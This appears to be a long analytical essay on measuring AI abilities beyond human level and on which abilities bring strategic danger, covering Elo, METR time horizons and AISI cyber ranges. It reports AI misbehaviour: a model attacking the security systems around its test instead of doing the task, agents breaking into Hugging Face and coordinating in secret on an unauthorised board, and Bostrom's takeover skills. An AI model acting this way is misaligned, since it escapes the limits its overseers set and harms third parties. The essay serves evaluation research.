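In "The next Turing tests" (*Science*, August 2026), Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five colleagues object to the assumption behind such charts. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, reports that they don't think AI progress is a single ladder to the human level and then past it. They argue that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people discuss AGI and superintelligence, even though researchers largely gave up the test years ago.

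They propose that evaluators ask instead whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether people who work with it become more capable or lose skills by relying on it, and whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, not only the person using it.

The case against a single ladder is strong when a system's abilities are uneven, as GPT-5's ten scores are. But a profile still has a ceiling if each score stops at the level of an educated adult. A system could be far beyond people on six of the ten abilities without the chart showing it. The question about people working with AI is better at capturing performance above the human level, because a doctor and a machine together may find more cancers than any doctor could alone. It is less informative about a system that works without people.

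Defenders of a fixed human mark can reply that public decisions often need a yes or a no. A driving examiner has to decide whether a candidate is safe on the road, not whether the candidate could win a Grand Prix. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Such a panel needs a mark as well as a description of strengths and weaknesses, and human ability is a mark that people outside the field can understand. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise says that its leaderboard should help the public judge how close AI is to human-level general intelligence.

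This is a good reply when a decision depends on whether a machine has reached the human score, but a weaker one when it depends on how far the machine has surpassed people in a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to create a pandemic or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI, so a government that waited for a score of 100% might act too late.

The useful part of the reply doesn't require capping the score at the mark, though. Drivers keep to a fixed speed limit of 50 with speedometers that go up to 200. ARC Prize could keep reporting whether a model has matched the median player and also report the uncapped ratio of actions.

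## Scales that continue past human level

ARC Prize can record move counts below the human figure because the rules of the game determine when a level is complete. Other scales continue past human level for a similar reason. The result of a contest depends on the opponent's play, the validity of a formal proof depends on the rules of logic, and the accuracy of a forecast depends on later events. All of these scales still stop somewhere, often because the opponents or the questions run out.

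### Contests

Chess ratings use a formula that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It turns the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. If A is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 1/10 and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of 800 points gives about 99%. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant, which is 10 for top players. A player with a 400-point lead therefore gains about 1 point for a win and loses about 9 for a defeat. A player's rating keeps rising as long as they score above expectation, and the formula has no cap at human level.

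Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human, 2882, in 2014. The strongest engines have ratings above 3600 on lists that enthusiasts compile from games between engines. If the two scales were equivalent, the gap of more than 700 points would mean that Carlsen at his peak would have scored less than 2% against these engines. But people rarely play in engine tournaments, so few games connect the two scales and the figure is rough.

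A rating also requires opponents who sometimes win or draw. If a program wins all 100 of its games against the strongest opponent available, the formula gives no finite rating. A small lead is unlikely, since a program 600 points ahead has an expected score of about 97% and, even without draws, would win 100 games in a row only about 5% of the time. But the result is compatible with a lead of either 700 or 7,000 points. Developers can avoid this problem by matching a program with its own earlier versions, so that every version has an opponent near its level.

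Chess has its own ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. A perfect player that drew nine games in ten against today's best engine and won the tenth would score 55%, which puts it only about 35 Elo points ahead. Engine testers often start games from unbalanced openings, because otherwise too many games are draws and the ratings bunch together.

Rating players on a single scale assumes that they fall into one order. KataGo's losses to a weak attacking program break this assumption. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a simpler example with three programs that play matching pennies, each settling into a fixed choice by the second round. The second program beats the first and the first beats the third, but the second and third tie.

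One alternative is to rank a program by the hardest class of opponents in which it beats every member. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that this would put a superb player that deliberately lost to one weak opponent in the lowest class, and might put people there too. They prefer to average results over many opponents, as in a sports league. That average depends on who is in the league, so KataGo would come near the top of a league of professionals but much lower in one full of programs that know the ring trick.

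### An average over every possible task

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, from their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*, takes such an average over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most.

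The formula doesn't depend on human performance, so the human score is just one point on the scale. The agent that collects the most weighted reward scores highest. Hutter had already described this ideal agent, AIXI, which no real computer could run.

No computer can calculate the score exactly either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the sum covers infinitely many environments, with unlimited time in each, and that no program can work out K in general. They also object that more than 99% of the weight goes to environments of fewer than eight bits. An environment that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so going from total failure to complete success there would raise an agent's score less than gaining a thousandth of a percentage point in a 3-bit environment. The measure also ignores speed, so a machine that thinks as well as a person but a thousand times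 faster gets the same score.

Leike and Hutter made a deeper objection in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the reference machine. For any two machines, the lengths can differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the environment. That difference matters little when programs are millions of bits long, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could design a language that gives a very short program to an environment that happens to reward one agent's habits. Leike and Hutter prove that the agent with the highest score under one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another, and conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

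The reply that nobody would choose such a perverse language is reasonable when two agents differ so much that they rank in the same order under every ordinary language. It doesn't help with close comparisons, because there is no agreed definition of an ordinary language.

Researchers have built practical tests on similar ideas. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, gave the same computer-generated tasks to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns which actions bring rewards. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, early tests of this kind worked well for comparing systems of the same sort but did not clearly show the huge difference between people and the programs of that time. They attribute this to the fact that human intelligence developed among other intelligent creatures, while a randomly drawn environment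 almost never contains one.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe the C-test, which uses number and letter sequences like those in IQ tests but calculates each question's difficulty using a variant of Kolmogorov complexity. An examiner can therefore make a question harder without first finding out how many people fail it, but the C-test measures only one ability.

### Results that anyone can check

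Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whether or not any mathematician can follow the argument. A machine can therefore get credit for a proof far beyond human ability.

Lean can't check that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which include no negatives. Someone who forgets this may state a much easier claim than they intended, and a machine could then get full marks for a trivial proof. People still have to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

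A benchmark made of unsolved problems can't stop at the human level, because the human score starts at zero. Some of these problems also have solutions that are easy to check. For example, suppose any two people in a group of 43 are either friends or strangers. Nobody knows whether the friendships can be arranged so that no five people are all friends with one another and no five are all strangers. There are 2^903 possible arrangements, far too many to search, but a laptop can quickly check a proposed one by going through all 962,598 groups of five.

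A machine that found such an arrangement would settle the question, but Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski published evidence in 1997 that none exists. If they are right, every machine that looks for one will fail, however able it is. So a benchmark of open problems can have a ceiling of this kind without anyone knowing where it is.

The label "unsolved" can also be misleading. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in the published literature. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Even when a model's solution is new, the problem may have remained open because few people had tried it. Once solved, the problem is of little use for testing later models, which may have been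 trained on the answer.

Forecasting scores have no human maximum either, so they can distinguish two forecasters however good both are. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose each event in a long series has an 80% chance of happening, on the best evidence available. A forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.16, and one who always says 70% will average 0.17.

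The difference is small compared with luck, so it takes about 250 independent questions before the better forecaster's lead is twice the size of a typical chance variation. The average score also can't fall below 0.16 if nobody can predict these events better than that. A forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040.

Text predictions can be checked immediately, because the next word is already on the page. Models passed the human level at predicting text some years ago. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, the measure of prediction error that Oh and Schuler used to assess skill.

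In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi supports the idea but objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Zvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so it is hard to compare companies' scores. Perplexity also has a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

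### Finding errors without the right answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models by looking for answers that contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so a tester who knows nothing about the weather can tell that at least one of them is wrong by 10 points or more.

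"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" applies its method to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Leela Chess Zero, an engine much stronger than any human, sometimes gave different evaluations to equivalent positions, such as mirror images of each other. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse at later dates, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

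No grandmaster could reliably correct Leela's evaluation of a difficult chess position, but anyone can see that a position and its mirror image are equally good and should get the same evaluation. This check works at any level of skill because the person running it only needs to know the consistency rule.

A model can pass such checks and still perform badly. One that gives every event a 50% chance always assigns an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. A chess engine that always overvalued bishops would evaluate mirror-image positions the same way and be wrong about both. A system that contradicts itself can also get excellent results, like the imaginary investment fund. Contradictions prove that a system makes errors, and bigger contradictions prove bigger errors, but they can't be used to rank systems by ability. Consistency checks are more useful for deciding when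 to distrust a system that is usually better than its users.

### Measuring in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. A machine may need only a few minutes for a task that takes them hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks.

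A task's length is the time people take to complete it, which METR estimates where it has no timings. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

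Suppose a model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

A scale that measures tasks by how long they take people doesn't stop at human level, since some tasks take a person a month and others take a career. In practice, METR's supply of long tasks limits the scale. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, of which 31 are estimated to take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Long tasks are expensive to time. The 2025 paper counts a month as 167 working hours, so timing three people on one month-long task would take about 500 hours of skilled work.

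METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so its estimated horizon lies beyond nearly all the data and depends on how the curve of success rate against task length continues. Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks. If its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, is 64 hours. If the odds fall by a third instead, the horizon is about 171 hours. Results on a few long tasks can't reliably distinguish the two curves.

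METR published a new version of its time horizon measurements on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. These tasks extend the scale, but an estimate of how long a person would take is weaker evidence than a measured time.

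Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. If the trend holds, adding tasks ten times as long would keep the scale usable for only about another year.

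Equal steps on this scale may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

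Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Without equal units, he thinks, claims that progress is exponential or slowing down describe the measure and may not describe the capability. An exponential rise in time horizons could still be useful to someone who cares about hours of work, such as an employer who pays for them.

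The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR's analysis uses the average time of the people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. Accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then look harder for people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be 7 or 37 hours.

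The doubling time is more robust and changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have had its strongest people attempt the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

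The 2025 paper also found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the field of work and the people who set the times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated rate at which coding agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

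By that measure, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours when METR's tasks gave a horizon of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, because tests that a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's figures come from everyday use and METR's from the strongest models on tasks with a definite end. Still, a gap of more than ten times is hard to explain by rough estimates of human time alone.

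The unit also can't measure a task that no person could complete, because there is no human time to record. And it doesn't separate tedious work from difficult work. Typing up 40 hours of interviews might take a person a month without involving any hard steps. A machine could have a horizon of a year on such tasks by being superhuman in speed or scale, without being superhuman in quality.

### Who sets and checks the questions

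"Cognitive-judge problem" is Hernández-Orallo's name for the failure to count the effort of solving a task separately from the effort of producing it and verifying the answer. The table makes this distinction for some of his examples and some additional ones.

| Task | Producing it | Solving it | Verifying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a huge number into two primes | Easy: multiply two primes | No practical method on ordinary computers | Easy: multiply again |
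| Prove a new theorem in Lean | Hard: find a good conjecture and state it correctly | Can defeat every mathematician | Easy for a computer |
| Identify a rare bird from a photograph | Hard: find the bird and confirm its species | Hard | Easy: compare with the label |
| Diagnose a doubtful case of cancer | Hard: find such a patient | Hard | Easy, but takes years |
| Find the shortest route through 100 towns | Easy | Hard | Hard to prove shortest, easy to compare with another route |
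| Translate a poem | Easy: choose a poem | Hard | Hard |

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and most computer scientists suspect that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Such problems are a good source of questions that are beyond human ability but whose answers can still be checked.

The row about routes shows that a scale doesn't always need a known best answer. If a machine's route is 900 kilometres long and the best human route is 1,000, the machine's route is 10% shorter, even if nobody knows whether a route of 850 exists. Engineers can compare the speed of two programs or the strength of two alloys in the same way. These scores keep improving with skill until they reach a mathematical or physical limit.

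Skills can be measured beyond human level when results can be scored by a rule, a computer or a real-world outcome. Such skills include playing games, proving formal theorems, optimising designs, forecasting near-term events and breaking into a practice computer network, where the intruder either reaches the target or doesn't. Superhuman skill at translating poetry, choosing a research direction or advising a government is much harder to measure, because people who are worse at these things than the machine may also fail to recognise when it has done them well.

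Measurements therefore tend to concentrate on skills where success can be checked automatically, which are also the skills developers find easiest to train. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led a model to succeed at a task, so it needs an automatic way of recognising success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A rising line on a capability chart can accurately record superhuman progress in mathematics but be a poor guide to progress in judgement.

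METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human judges are good enough for tests like these as long as the models are clearly worse than they are. Judges become unreliable when they reject an evaluation because its purpose is too subtle for them to notice. And if the right score for a philosophical argument is whatever experts gave it, a model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose marks, as it would in a likeness test.

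Hernández-Orallo proposes letting machines do the judging. People can become better judges with training, but he expects them to plateau because their time, motivation and ability are limited. In what he calls adversarial testing, the machine under test has no human to imitate and is tested by another machine. The tester looks for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, since both kinds reveal little, and both machines can learn as they go. This is easiest to automate for problems that take less work to produce and verify than to solve.

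METR's result suggests that machines were not yet ready to take over the harder part of the tester's job, which is designing a useful evaluation. Someone would also have to find out whether a machine judge can be trusted. One way is to put an error into a proof or translation that experts have checked and see whether the judge finds it. A judge that misses many such errors is unreliable, but one that finds them all could still miss kinds of error that people don't know how to make.

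## Which abilities bring strategic advantage and danger

To judge how dangerous an AI system could be, we need to know which abilities matter, as well as how far each one extends past the human level. Superhuman skill at Go endangers nobody, but a machine with only ordinary skill at breaking into computers can do great harm if it uses that skill ten thousand times a day.

### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

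In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A government, a company or an AI system could hold such a lead. But a system can be dangerous with much less, such as the ability to black out a country's power grid for a month.

Bostrom also names six skills, which he calls cognitive superpowers, that would help an AI take control. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's summaries, gives the use of each:

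- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

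Bostrom considers these skills superpowers relative to other agents. A program that finds software flaws is a superpower for the first group that owns it, but much less of one after defenders have spent a month using the same program to find and fix the flaws.

An AI with one superpower can also use it to gain others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research might give itself social skills it lacked. *Superintelligence 8* suggests that intelligence amplification probably matters most, but that a system with only human-level social skills and a lot of money could likely use the money to get human researchers to improve it.

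Social manipulation is the only strategically important skill that an imitation game tests directly. A judge can ask about hacking or business, but a witness may be much better or worse at them than its answers suggest.

### From effects to danger

The case against using likeness scores to track danger has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How much harm a system could do depends on the effects it can bring about.
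2. Those effects depend on the system's skill relative to the defenders', its speed, the number of copies running and how well the copies coordinate.
3. Beyond the human level, a likeness score doesn't rise with any of these.
4. So beyond the human level, a likeness score can't track how much harm a system could do.

This argument is about the harm a system could do. The harm it actually does also depends on its inclinations and on who controls it, and a more capable system can be less inclined to do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated hacking test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

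Skill relative to defenders matters because the same attack can succeed or fail depending on how quickly the defenders react. Suppose a software flaw becomes public on Monday and a company repairs it on Friday. An attacker who needs a week to write a program that exploits the flaw is too late, while one who needs a day can get in from Tuesday until the repair on Friday. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, not days.

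A program that usually fails can still be dangerous if many copies of it run. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of breaking into any given network. If 500 copies each attack a different network, five will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

Copies of an AI that share what they learn can achieve more than the same number working alone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on that scale even when their developer intended to prevent it. How much the messages helped is unknown,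 because nobody ran the same number of agents without the board.

There is already some evidence that speed and low cost can increase harm without any new skill. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency's account of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave them nothing ordinary attackers lacked, but their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

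A likeness score doesn't measure most of these abilities. A judge in an imitation game talks to one machine at a time, so the machine's win rate is the same whether its owner runs one copy or a million. Coordination doesn't affect the win rate either, because the judge never observes it. Both gaps exist at every level of skill, even below the human level. Speed and superhuman skill lower the score if the machine displays them and leave it unchanged if the machine hides them.

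A likeness score does not reliably track how dangerous a system is. Two systems can have the same score and differ greatly in the harm they could do, and a system can become more dangerous while its score stays flat. The score is still good evidence of the risk of one kind of harm, impersonation.

### Four combinations

If human likeness and danger can vary independently, it should be possible for both human-like and non-human-like systems to be either dangerous or harmless. Real systems illustrate the two harmless kinds, but the two dangerous kinds need hypothetical examples.

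| | Little strategic danger | Great strategic danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like in conversation** | GPT-4.5 with a persona (real) | A network attacker that can also play a persona (hypothetical) |
| **Not human-like in conversation** | ELIZA (real) | A network attacker that can only issue commands (hypothetical) |

GPT-4.5 with a persona had passed Jones and Bergen's test by March 2025. ELIZA, which can only rearrange a user's sentences, lost most of its games. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on hacking puzzles in which they must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. GPT-4.5 could fool people, which is dangerous in its own way, but it was far from being able to take over computer networks.

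If a dangerous program could break into well-protected networks but communicated only by sending commands to other computers, any judge would immediately identify it as a machine. If its makers then connected it to a chatbot with a convincing persona, its win rate could rise from 0% to 50% while its ability to break into networks stayed the same.

GPT-6 Astra is a real model that is very good at hacking, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table. Its row is unknown because Jones and Bergen's experiments did not include it, and we can't infer from its hacking skill how well it would pass for a person.

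These cases prove that a likeness score can't guarantee anything about danger, but likeness and danger may still be related in practice, since most real systems might fall into two of the four boxes.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures models' hacking ability by what they achieve in cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks built by experts, with computers, services and weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in sequence. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

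In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps let AISI compare models that never finished.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could easily be chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

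Both networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote in April that tests like these would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Its shorter hacking tasks were already becoming too easy. The newer Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate the task length at which models start to fail.

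AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing secret commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its defences, which included encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on individual computers. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no planted route for the attacker to find. The model started with no login credentials and had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research department. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

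AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on 1 December 2026 that both models had solved Zero Energy. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
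| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Both Astra models succeeded every time, so their success rates don't distinguish them, but the newer model was almost three times as fast and cost less than half as much. Cost also limits how many copies an attacker could run. At $168 per successful run, $10,000 would pay for about 60.

None of these figures requires a comparison with a person. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It also notes that AI struggles with some hacking tasks that people finish quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A judge who expected the models to have the usual human mix of hacking skills could therefore overestimate or underestimate them.

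The results do not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows security feature, and no human team was watching for intruders. A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected parts of the network sooner than AISI intended. The network had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

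Other features of the test may have led AISI to underestimate the models. Help Net Security lists larger budgets, better supporting software and human guidance as possible improvements. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the models' ability on this network, but not for what they could do to a real company, because the test had no defenders. Haigh still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

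The largest gap in this evidence is whether the models could avoid detection. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 100% on individual tasks both in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, Astra scored 52%, only one point above Sol.

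### Thresholds that describe effects

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop many of the leading models, decide when they need stronger safeguards by using thresholds that describe what a model could bring about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts each threshold from a threat model, which is an account of how a kind of ability could lead to severe harm. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

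- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and write working programs to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Both conditions depend partly on skill relative to defenders, since the targets must be well protected. Neither involves conversation. They have no upper limit, so a model that could break into every computer on Earth would meet both, but the conditions would not distinguish it from a model that barely qualified.

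On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later released it with added safeguards.

OpenAI based the designation on several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write programs that exploit known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of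 a well-protected operating system.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI, but the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened", and OpenAI's threshold doesn't define the word or say how many systems count as "many". Zero Energy later provided independent evidence for the second condition, on a network that was well protected but unmonitored. The designation is reasonable on this evidence, but the threshold's loose terms leave much to OpenAI's judgement.

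Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar structure. It required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This standard uses human ability as a baseline, since it compares what people can do with and without the model, but it does not reward the model for resembling a person.

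### When the danger is likeness itself

A fraudster who phones a grandmother and pretends to be her grandson succeeds by resembling him. When a machine does the same, the dangerous ability is imitation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen describe the imitation game as a measure of whether a machine can replace a person without anyone noticing, and of how well it can deceive people about what it is. They mention that this ability can be used to trick people into giving up information and to spread false information.

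In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass as human "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. A forger gains nothing by making a banknote better than a real one, so the best forgery is an exact copy. Likewise, a test of impersonation should give its highest score to human-level performance. Indistinguishability tests are the right way to find out whether people can still tell if they are talking to a person or a machine, provided the judges and conversations are like those in real life.

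Even for fraud, the score leaves out the number of conversations. Suppose a human fraudster makes 50 calls a day and deceives 2% of the people they call, or one person a day. A machine that is equally convincing but makes 100,000 calls a day deceives 2,000. Even the best possible judge could only guess which caller was the machine, so the machine's likeness score is 50%, but it does 2,000 times as much harm.

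Persuasion also differs from impersonation, because a speaker can change someone's mind without hiding what it is. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The amount raised can keep rising past the best human's result, unlike a likeness score.

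The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would meet if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, whether or not it seemed human. OpenAI later stopped tracking persuasion because it decided that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that society as a whole must deal with some aspects of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results strengthen his case, since they suggest that AI can already surpass professionals at changing what people do.

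### Likeness as an early proxy

A defender of the Turing test can argue that it was a good early indicator of danger, even though it measures something else. The training that makes a language model better at conversation also makes it better at programming, so the two abilities may improve together. Doctors similarly use a child's height to check for illness, although being short is not a disease.

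History gives this some support. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older language models in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Those models were also poor hackers. According to AISI's April 2026 report, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks. By 2025, some models were passing the test, and by 2026, some were completing simulated attacks on networks.

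The test also has an advantage over fixed sets of questions because its judges can choose new questions and press on a weak answer, which makes it hard for a machine to succeed by memorising answers. OpenAI had to replace ExploitBench because of memorised answers.

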